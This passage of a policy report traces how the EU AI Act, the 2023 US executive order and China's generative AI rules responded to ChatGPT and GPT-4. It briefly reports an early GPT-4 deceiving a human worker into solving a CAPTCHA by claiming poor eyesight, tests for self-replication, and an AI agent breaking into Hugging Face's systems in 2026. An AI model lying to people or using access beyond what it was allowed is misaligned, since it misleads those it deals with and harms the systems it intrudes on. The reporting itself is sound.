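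Documents are firmer evidence than meeting counts. Minutes of a March 2023 Commission meeting, which the group obtained through a freedom-of-information request, record Microsoft asking for rules based on the risk of applications rather than on the technology. OpenAI had made the same argument to the EU shortly before it released ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the rules, but later withdrew the threat.

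The Swedish government released papers that companies had sent to member states during the trilogue. Google wrote in early September that the law should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when they were deployed for high-risk uses. Microsoft (2023) accepted a duty to document its models but wanted the documentation to be "appropriate" instead of "extensive". It also asked negotiators to remove the independent experts and to exempt models that a developer had not placed on the market. Meta sent a 134-page table setting the three institutions' texts beside its own proposed wording. All three companies opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training material.

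The American government also sent European policymakers suggested edits in August. One would have let the experts checking foundation models be "sufficiently" independent rather than fully independent.

Mistral AI, a French start-up founded in May 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised it from its founding, wrote that the foundation-model rules in effect prohibited European language models. Aleph Alpha, a German competitor, had raised $500 million. Corporate Europe Observatory connects the two companies to the positions of France and Germany through these investments, O's role and statements by ministers. These links make it plausible that the companies influenced the two governments, but they are weaker evidence than the position papers of Google and Microsoft.

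### The argument about European competitiveness

Soon after Parliament's vote, about 150 executives and others signed an open letter headed *Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories included Cédric O and Mistral's three founders, as well as the chief executive of Siemens, the chairman of Airbus and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

They began by comparing the technology's importance to that of the internet and silicon chips. They argued that countries with the most powerful language models would have a decisive competitive advantage. The models would also shape culture, because people would use them as everyday assistants and in place of search engines. In their view, Europe would lose both income and influence if it had no models of its own.

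They thought Parliament's text would produce that result. It regulated foundation models regardless of use, so a developer would face heavy compliance costs and liability even if customers used its model harmlessly. They expected innovative firms to move abroad and investors to withdraw their money, which would open a productivity gap with the United States.

The signatories also argued that little was known about the real risks, business models or applications of generative AI, so detailed legal duties would probably miss the actual problems. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave their application to an expert EU body that could adjust them as risks became clearer. They accepted a duty of care in development, standard labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release, and wrote that such requirements "must be enforced". They hoped for a binding agreement with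 the United States so that American competitors would face the same rules.

Trade associations also objected to parts of the Act's design. On 29 September 2023, industry groups warned in *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* that some proposed measures would defeat the Act's own aims. CCIA Europe, which led the 15 signatory associations, urged negotiators to regulate high-risk applications and leave the underlying models alone. In *European startup and AI associations call for an AI Act*, a group of start-up associations advised against new provisions for every application "that stirs up public attention" and gave ChatGPT as an example.

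The argument about knowledge was the strongest of these, because nobody had an established way to measure the risks of a foundation model. A duty that a company can't interpret costs it money without protecting anyone. Compliance also takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget than of Google's.

The economic argument is weaker, because most European companies were likely to use models rather than build them. Many of the signatories ran retailers, manufacturers and transport firms. If a model's developer has no obligations to its customers, they must meet the high-risk duties without knowing how the developer trained the model. Kutterer similarly argues that the rules agreed in the trilogue bind a few developers and benefit everyone who builds on their models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, doubted that Europe would catch up in any case.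 He told Corporate Europe Observatory that he expected Europeans to build applications on American models.

### Two tiers and the November breakdown

By October the negotiators were discussing a way to spare smaller developers the strictest rules. All foundation models would be subject to some rules, and a top tier of "very capable" ones, whose abilities people might not yet fully understand, would be subject to more. Developers of top-tier models would need a strategy for reducing risks, and independent auditors would examine the models regularly. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten developers would have models in this tier.

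The press reported the plan on 17 October, but Microsoft already knew of it. In a paper dated 13 October, the company asked member states to regulate only the most capable models. Google wanted negotiators to reject the top tier, which it compared to regulating how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the result.

The EU's three institutions had agreed on tiers at a trilogue meeting before France, Germany and Italy objected, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated draft obligations in early November. France, supported by Germany and Italy, then opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. On 10 November Euractiv reported that the whole AI Act was at risk. A long delay could have left it to a new Parliament, since European elections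 were due in June 2024.

About a week later, Italy, France and Germany set out their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a *non-paper*, which is an informal document that governments circulate during negotiations. They wrote that the risks of AI lie in its applications "rather than in the technology itself", and that the EU needed a framework in which European companies could emerge and carry its values. They opposed both "un-tested norms" for foundation models and the two tiers.

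They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Each developer would have to publish a *model card*, a short description of a model's size, intended use, limits, and results from tests for bias and security. A public body could help write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. Sanctions would follow only if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches during an observation period, and only after an impact assessment.

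This approach had the merit of gathering information before fixing the rules. But the information would have come mainly from developers describing their own models, and a regulator that found a false or empty model card could at first have done little more than publicise it. The opposition to tiers is also odd on competitive grounds, because tiers would have spared small European firms the heaviest duties. Perhaps the governments expected Mistral and Aleph Alpha to reach the top tier soon.

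A Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war".

### From the Spanish compromise to the December deal

On 28 November the Spanish presidency sent member states a merged text. In the cover note, the Council of the EU wrote that its own Article 4b and Parliament's Article 28b focused on different parts of the supply chain for much the same reasons. The compromise kept Parliament's central idea of binding duties on the model and renamed foundation models *general-purpose AI models*.

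The text also kept the tiers. A model in the upper tier would carry *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The presidency said this tier was needed because a model's outputs "may not be known and understood" when the developer releases it. The Council, which a year earlier had defined general-purpose systems by what their providers intended, was now considering rules based on the possibility that providers might not know what their own models would do.

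The compromise also contained parts of the French, German and Italian paper. The presidency called the new obligations "very limited", let developers show compliance through codes of practice, and planned to mention model cards in a recital. It asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models that posed no systemic risk.

The decisive talks began on 6 December and ended with an agreement on 8 December, after what Gstrein and colleagues call an unprecedented 36-hour negotiation. The institutions announced it around midnight, so some accounts date it to 9 December. Kutterer analysed the deal from a leaked draft of 7 December. The November text would have required every developer to evaluate its model by standardised methods, but the December draft required this only for models with systemic risk. The negotiators also lowered the training compute above which the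 law presumes such risk, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, so the presumption would cover more models.

Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May.

### What Articles 51 to 56 require

The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how the developer releases it. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

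Under Articles 51 and 52, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Models trained with enough compute are presumed to qualify, and the Commission can designate others on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. When deciding, it may consider factors such as the number of business users. A developer whose model has high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is an exception.

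Article 53 sets the duties for all developers. They must:

- keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Article 54 adds that a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

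The open-source exemption removes the two documentation duties and the need for a representative. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, presumably because the weights don't reveal that data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

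Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

The table compares this result with Parliament's article of June 2023.

| Duty | Article 28b: all foundation models | Final Act: all general-purpose models | Final Act: systemic risk |
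|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Involve independent experts | Yes | No | Not in the Act itself |
| Document the model for customers | Yes | Yes, except open source | Yes |
| Summarise training content publicly | Generative models only, for copyrighted data | Yes | Yes |
| Ensure cybersecurity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Register the model | Yes | No | Developer notifies the Commission, which publishes a list |

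The large companies got some of what they had asked for. The final text dropped the requirement to involve independent experts and spared most developers the duty to assess risks. But Google failed to stop the top tier, Microsoft failed to free all other models from duties, and the final text kept and broadened the requirement to disclose training content. *Byte by byte* claimed in November 2023, before the deal, that the technology companies had largely succeeded in preventing requirements for foundation models, but the final text does not support that claim.

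Kutterer finds the definitions circular. The law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and systemic risk as risk specific to those capabilities. Yet most of the dangers OpenAI listed for GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller models. Disinformation, for instance, might be serious and widespread without being specific to the most capable models, and it is unclear whether a developer would then have to treat it as a systemic risk. The drafters had tied risk to intended use in April 2021, but in December 2023 the negotiators tied the heaviest duties to capability, with no agreed way to measure how capability produces risk.

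### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. Article 56 leaves the methods to codes of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance until the EU's standards bodies produce a formal standard.

One reason for using a code was limited knowledge of systemic risk. Kutterer found no common method for defining it in early 2024, and little experience of assessing it anywhere in the technology sector. Another reason was that the negotiators were trying to finish before the elections. A code is also easier to revise than a regulation, and it gave the three governments something close to the instrument they had asked for. Unlike in their proposal, however, the duties are binding law, so a developer that does not follow the code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

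Under the Council's 2022 text, the main duties would not have applied until the Commission adopted implementing acts. The final law set a start date for the duties, so companies would have to comply even if a late code left them short of guidance.

The Code of Practice was late. The Act called for it by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties started. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused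 to sign. Mistral signed two years after its founders signed the letter against Parliament's text.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers began. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict a model's sale. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

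The Act's parts are taking effect in nearly the reverse of the order in which the EU wrote them. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were the core of the 2021 proposal, but a 2026 amending law postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A company that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model can therefore already demand information from the model's developer, though its own high-risk duties have not started.

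When enforcement began, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that "Europe anticipated this development", meaning the new scale of risk from the most advanced models (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). Her claim fits the negotiators of 2023 better than the Commission, whose 2021 proposal had no rules for such models. The negotiators included risks from loss of control and cyberattack before there was much evidence of either.

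In July 2026, shortly before the Commission's new powers took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that Europe had stayed silent. Several research and campaign groups asked the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

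The AI Office has limited means for this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, and it has opened three new channels for information: a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, and a way for companies that build on a model to report its developer (*EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, The Brussels Times). Regulators therefore no longer depend entirely on what developers choose to disclose.

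The AI Office first used its new powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

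Such requests come before formal proceedings. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, says the office was very cooperative before August and takes the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to be ready. By early December 2026, no fine or formal evaluation of a model under these rules appears to have become public.

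## GPT-4 and the US executive order of October 2023

In late 2022 the United States had no federal bill comparable to the AI Act, and the government mostly gave advice about AI. Two documents from the months around ChatGPT's launch show what officials then believed: the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), published on 4 October, and the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Neither created a legal duty. A year after the Blueprint, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government.

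### What officials believed in late 2022

The Blueprint's foreword cites patient-care systems that proved unsafe, ineffective or biased, and algorithms that companies use in hiring and credit decisions. The White House's *Applying the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* says the principles cover automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. Software that ranks job applications qualifies because it can keep someone from being hired. The typical harm comes from a system that an organisation already uses in decisions about people.

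The Blueprint's drafters planned for new technology by avoiding a technical definition of AI, because such definitions change quickly. The White House's *Examples of Automated Systems* extends the scope to systems "that may not yet exist". The first of the five principles, which Digital Policy Alert's *US* (2022) reproduces, calls for testing before deployment and includes the option of not deploying a system. It also calls for protection against unsafe outcomes "beyond the intended use". On this point the Blueprint was broader than the 2021 EU proposal, which tied risk to intended purpose.

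The Blueprint fits less well when a model is dangerous because of what it can do for a user. If a criminal uses a text model to write phishing messages, no automated system makes a decision about the victim. *Summary of the AI Bill of Rights and Policy Implications*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks for language in the Blueprint that could apply to AI as a threat to human survival. It finds the first principle by far the easiest to adapt and little to use in the one on discrimination.

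NIST told organisations to rank risks by the context in which they use a system, but recognised that a company selling a pre-trained model often won't know how customers use it. An appendix on how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software includes the difficulty of predicting failures that arise from "emergent properties of large-scale pre-trained models". NIST also conceded that earlier guidance could not deal with the risks of generative AI, and advised organisations to stop development where "catastrophic risks are present".

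Most entries in that appendix describe ways AI can fail, such as through unsuitable data or behaviour that nobody can explain. A model that helps with a cyberattack hasn't failed in this sense, because it has done what the user asked. The framework mentions misuse under security, but the appendix has no entry for models that are dangerous because they are capable.

Most of the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework predates ChatGPT. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the Blueprint's drafters, says in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) that he worked at the White House from May 2021 to August 2022. Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) describes the framework as the result of an 18-month project.

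The beliefs behind these texts were more incomplete than false, since biased hiring tools remained harmful after better chatbots appeared. As with the EU proposal, the gap may also have been deliberate, because the Blueprint's purpose was to protect civil rights.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 together with a *system card*, a long report on the model's dangers and what the company had done about them. More than 50 outside experts had helped with *red-teaming*, another name for adversarial testing. Several of their findings concerned abilities that the Blueprint had not discussed:

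- On weapons, OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to let somebody build one, but that the model could make relevant information easier to find than a search engine would.
- On cyberattacks, the model helped with parts of the work, such as drafting phishing messages, but was unreliable at harder tasks.
- On autonomy, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center tested early versions for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources. Its preliminary tests found them ineffective at this. During one exercise, however, the model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight.

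OpenAI then trained the released version to refuse dangerous requests more often. All of this information came from OpenAI, which was selling the model, though it did publish unflattering findings.

According to the system card, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the company had the model and was studying its risks about two months before the White House published the Blueprint. Even at launch, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Officials therefore had to guess how much bigger GPT-4 was than its predecessor, or ask OpenAI.

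### How the news reached Biden

Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, showed Biden ChatGPT on a laptop in the Oval Office. She described the session in a WIRED interview, *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024). Biden had just given the singer Bruce Springsteen a medal and joked about a lawsuit between their home states, New Jersey and Delaware. Prabhakar's team had the chatbot explain the case to a first grader, write a legal brief for the Supreme Court and turn the dispute into a Springsteen song. An image generator then made a picture of Biden's dog behind his desk.

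Biden said, "Wow, I can't believe it could do that." When Levy asked which issues engaged the president most after the demonstration, Prabhakar said the main change in that period was in "his sense of urgency".

Levy dates the session to March 2023. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) quotes a White House official who put it in April and said that Biden also saw fake videos of himself. Prabhakar spoke of "demonstrations", so there may have been more than one. Springsteen received his medal on 21 March, a week after GPT-4 came out. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use GPT-4 by then, so the session may have used it, but neither account identifies the model.

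On 4 April Biden met his council of science advisers to discuss AI. *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Ambrose, 2023) reports that he pointed to the Blueprint in his public remarks before the private session. Asked whether AI was dangerous, he replied, "It remains to be seen. It could be" (*Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers on Science*). He had not publicly committed to new rules.

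Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the White House's work on AI, gave a slightly different account of what alarmed the president. He said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone", and mentioned fake images of Biden and his dog, bad poetry, and software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*). Reed and Biden also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said it gave the president more to worry about.

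*The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed in Politico Magazine, traces some of his concern to a meeting that spring with three staff members from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit he had helped to set up. They warned him that generative tools would soon find holes in computer code instantly and imitate voices. One of them said society had already lost its first battle with AI, over social media. Reed came away more convinced that people would struggle to tell what was real.

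Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, briefed White House officials in spring 2023 on how chatbots might help people who wanted to cause an outbreak. His warning drew on tests of Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which had hired him to look for such dangers. That summer, members of Biden's cabinet tried out ChatGPT at a meeting. One asked it to make a bioweapon, which it couldn't do, according to the profile. Reed said that the White House worried about homemade bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do".

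Former president Barack Obama also gave advice. Landers and Barr report that he met AI company leaders, academics and members of Congress, and discussed AI with Biden over lunch in June. Most of the advice came through personal contacts and meetings.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 or AI in general?

Prabhakar's account concerns ChatGPT, and Levy says the order came about "because ChatGPT had stunned the world". The Conversation's *Biden's executive order puts civil rights in the middle of the AI* likewise credits ChatGPT and similar systems with adding urgency to the debate after the Blueprint. The fakes that Reed described cannot have come from GPT-4 alone, because it produced only text when it was released. The reported briefing on biology drew on a competitor's model. Politico's profile places GPT-4's release just before the May meeting between the White House and company heads, but doesn't claim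 that one led to the other.

The best documentary evidence that GPT-4 figured in US policy is in the commitments that companies made to the White House in July 2023. Where these commitments concerned particular models, they covered only new models more powerful overall than any already available, and GPT-4 was listed first among the examples of available models. Officials were therefore using GPT-4 as one of the markers of the state of the technology by July. Campaigners had done the same in March, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter a week after the model's release, calling for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4.

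Another possible link between GPT-4 and the order is the set of risks tested. OpenAI's system card covered weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. All three appear in the July commitments, and the October order calls for test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. Officials may have taken the list from GPT-4's testers, but they may equally have taken it from Anthropic, which was running similar tests, or from people who had worried about these dangers for years.

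The officials involved provide strong evidence that ChatGPT and generative AI more broadly influenced the White House. The evidence that GPT-4 did is mostly circumstantial. Its most likely effect was on how fast officials thought AI was improving. ChatGPT had shown them what a chatbot could do, and GPT-4, a much better model, followed within four months. The order's opening section cites "the rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing", which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

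Biden's view that the government had dealt with social media too late also shaped the response. Reed had spent years campaigning on the issue, and in 2021 he gave a colleague a handwritten list of problems in technology policy, with AI at the bottom. According to Politico, the initiative shifted to the White House after a federal privacy bill failed in Congress in 2022. When ChatGPT arrived, Biden's staff already distrusted technology companies and expected little from Congress.

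### The May meeting and the July commitments

On 4 May 2023 the White House brought in the chief executives of OpenAI, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Anthropic. Biden later said in *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that he and Vice President Kamala Harris had wanted to underscore the companies' responsibility. According to Politico's profile, officials told the companies to come back in a month with ideas for the rules that should govern them.

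Reed's office then worked with the companies on a text. On 21 July seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to:

- have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, including for biological and cyber risks;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated content.

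Some critics called the commitments toothless. Administration officials replied that they had got what was possible in a month. The companies agreed quickly because they had helped write the commitments and could not be fined for breaking them. The government also learned little from the commitments, because each company decided which test results to share and how fully.

### What the order required

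Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled the president telling him that they couldn't "move at a normal government pace". Biden reviewed the text of the order with aides in a meeting that was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70, and signed it four days later, on 30 October 2023. The order gave agencies dozens of tasks, on matters from visas to workers' rights, with deadlines of up to a year.

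The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) kept concerns from 2022, such as discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, and promised to build on the Blueprint and the NIST framework. It also added a category that neither document had used, the *dual-use foundation model*. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, is generally trained on unlabelled data, and performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

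The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards that stop users from accessing the dangerous ability. Like the European Parliament in June, officials in Washington had thus started to regulate what a model can do, in addition to what organisations do with it.

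Section 4.2 created a reporting duty based on this definition. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Subject | What a company had to report |
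|---|---|
| Training | Current and planned training, and how the company protects it from sophisticated attackers |
| Weights | Who owns and holds them, and how the company guards them |
| Safety tests | Results of red-teaming, and what the company did to reduce the dangers |
| Hardware | The location and total computing power of any very large computing cluster |

Under the order, a developer planning a large enough model would have had to tell the government about the project at the planning stage, then report who held the finished weights, and later share its testers' findings. The public learned of GPT-4 seven months after its training ended, and OpenAI never officially disclosed its training compute. The order would have given officials both facts early for a later model large enough to qualify.

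In Leveson's terms, section 4.2 created a feedback channel and hardly any other control. It gave no agency the power to approve a model, delay it or order changes. That was a sensible first step because the government didn't know how dangerous the next models would be, and it could use the reports to judge whether it needed stronger rules. The order also commissioned further measurement. The Energy Department had to build tools for testing models, and the Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how AI might help people misuse biology or chemistry. NIST had to write a generative AI companion to its risk management framework. The companion came out in July 2024, and its list of 12 risks includes access to information about chemical and biological weapons.

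Section 4.2 also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented their computers to train large models. The reports would not have covered foreign developers that used their own machines.

*What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) summarises the order as requiring large developers to share their safety tests with the government. This main channel was also weak because, until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report only the results of relevant tests they had conducted, and the order did not oblige them to run any. A careless company could therefore have avoided reporting a biological misuse risk by never testing for it. The government would also have relied on the developer's own measurements, much as the health officials at Walkerton depended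 on the water manager.

### Objections to the order

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to secure military supplies, and critics objected that the executive order stretched it to supervise a civilian technology in peacetime. Republicans on a House subcommittee made this complaint the theme of a March 2024 hearing titled *White House Overreach on AI*. Critics argued that if the act covers tests of a chatbot, a president could use it to regulate almost any industry without asking Congress.

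The order's defenders could argue that the Defense Production Act counts protecting critical infrastructure as part of national defence and lets the government demand information from companies. The Commerce Department had long used that power for compulsory surveys of industrial suppliers. Asking for a report is also a much milder use of the act than ordering a factory to make something. These arguments defend a survey well, but they are weaker support for a permanent reporting system aimed at products that might become dangerous later. No court had settled whether the act allowed such a system by the time the order ended.

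The second complaint was that the order would burden companies. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, called it a red-tape wish list, and others feared that reporting duties would entrench large firms that could afford the lawyers. This objection was weak at first when applied to section 4.2. When the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in September 2024, requiring quarterly reports, it estimated that they would affect no more than 15 companies. These were among the richest in the industry, and several had already promised to run safety tests. The objection was stronger as a warning about the future, because the department could change the technical conditions and bring in smaller developers.

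Other critics doubted that the government could do everything it had promised. Daniel Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, saw "a huge gap between goals and reality" throughout the order, as quoted in ITIF's *White House Offers a New Strategy for AI* (2023). Stanford Law School's *The politics of Biden’s vast new AI order* cites the law professor Daniel Ho, who noted that Washington had struggled to carry out earlier orders on AI. Prabhakar told Levy that agencies had met all the 90-day deadlines, and the White House announced in January 2024 that it had begun to compel reports from developers. But meeting deadlines is weak evidence of good work. The companies' reports remained confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they changed any official's mind.

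Supporters worried more about how long the order would last. The think tank Center for a New American Security's *Biden Took the First Step With AI Commitments* (2023) welcomed the order and urged Congress to take up the subject in the coming months. Congress did not pass a law giving the reporting requirement a firmer legal basis, so any later president could end it by revoking the order. The Commerce Department had not finished its rules when Biden left office.

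### Revocation and the 2026 accord

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, where it accused Biden's order of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The decision therefore wasn't a response to DeepSeek's R1, which was also released on 20 January.

The revocation was one line in a long list of Biden's orders and gave no reason specific to AI. Trump gave his reasons on 23 January, when he signed Executive Order 14179. It called for AI free of "ideological bias" and directed officials to identify and undo actions taken under Biden's order that hindered American leadership in AI. An accompanying fact sheet described the old requirements as "unnecessarily burdensome".

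No new evidence about AI seems to have prompted the revocation. Trump's officials gave more weight to the burden of rules and to competition with other countries, but they did not claim that models were less capable than Biden had believed, or that the reports had shown them to be safe. The reporting system had barely started, so no one could check whether the government had dropped a useful control too early or removed a needless burden.

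At first the Trump administration relied on voluntary cooperation. It kept the testing institute that Biden's officials had set up at NIST, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and asked it to work with willing companies. California adopted some binding rules in September 2025, with a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

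On 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

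Four of the six companies had also signed the July 2023 commitments. The accord goes further than those commitments by asking for outside auditors, who could help the government check what developers report about themselves. But its legal force is much closer to that of the 2023 commitments than to that of section 4.2, under which a company would have broken the law by withholding its test results.

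## China's generative AI rules, from the April 2023 draft to the Interim Measures

China had binding rules on AI-generated content before ChatGPT came out, written by its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Founded in 2014, the CAC belongs to both the Communist Party and the government, and exists mainly to control what people see online. It can issue regulations without a vote in the legislature, so when it decided that its rules did not suit chatbots, it published a new draft within five months of ChatGPT's release. The final text, the Interim Measures, followed in July 2023 and was much milder in several places.

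### Rules for news feeds and face swaps

The first of the earlier rules covered recommendation algorithms, which choose what each app user sees. Matt Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) traces the rule to a dispute over Toutiao, ByteDance's news app. ByteDance's founder told an interviewer in 2016 that Toutiao had no values to teach and needed no editor-in-chief. The party's main newspaper replied in an editorial that an age of algorithms needed editors even more. Until then, the party had been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story.

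From March 2022, companies had to intervene manually in their lists of popular topics and let users turn off personalised recommendations. The CAC also created an algorithm registry. Under Article 24 of the rule, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a company whose service could influence public opinion had to file its details within ten working days *after* starting the service.

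The second rule was a response to deepfakes. In February 2019 an internet user swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from an old television drama, and the video spread across the Chinese internet. While officials studied the problem, the technology company Tencent promoted a milder term for deepfakes, *deep synthesis*, which the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), adopted. The CAC approved the *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) at a meeting on 3 November 2022. The CAC and two ministries signed the rule on 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it took effect on 10 January 2023.

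A company that offered deep synthesis had to:

- check each user's real identity, for example through a phone number;
- review what users typed in and what the system produced;
- put a visible label on content that could mislead the public;
- tell users to get a person's consent before editing that person's face or voice;
- file with the algorithm registry, if the service could influence public opinion.

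Officially, these provisions already covered chatbots. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an English text of the rule, includes technology for "question-and-answer dialogues" in its definition of deep synthesis. But the provisions left a gap because the drafters were thinking of someone making a false video or recording and passing it on to people who took it for real. A label works well against that. It does little when someone asks a chatbot about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, because that person already knows a machine is answering and the party is worried about the answer itself.

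*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) explains that CAC officials therefore judged their new rule insufficient. It cites the weakness of labels for text, the increasingly general purpose of the technology, and a gap for services that run offline. The provisions also required companies to keep training data secure and respect personal information, but set no standard for what the data contained. This hardly mattered for a face-swapping app, but a chatbot can produce a view on almost any subject from the text it learned from, so the CAC now wanted to regulate that text as well.

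The CAC's process model thus covered harm incompletely, even though its definition of the technology was broad. It is harder to judge whether the process model was also outdated, since GPT-3 could already write fluent text on most subjects in 2020.

### The draft of 11 April 2023

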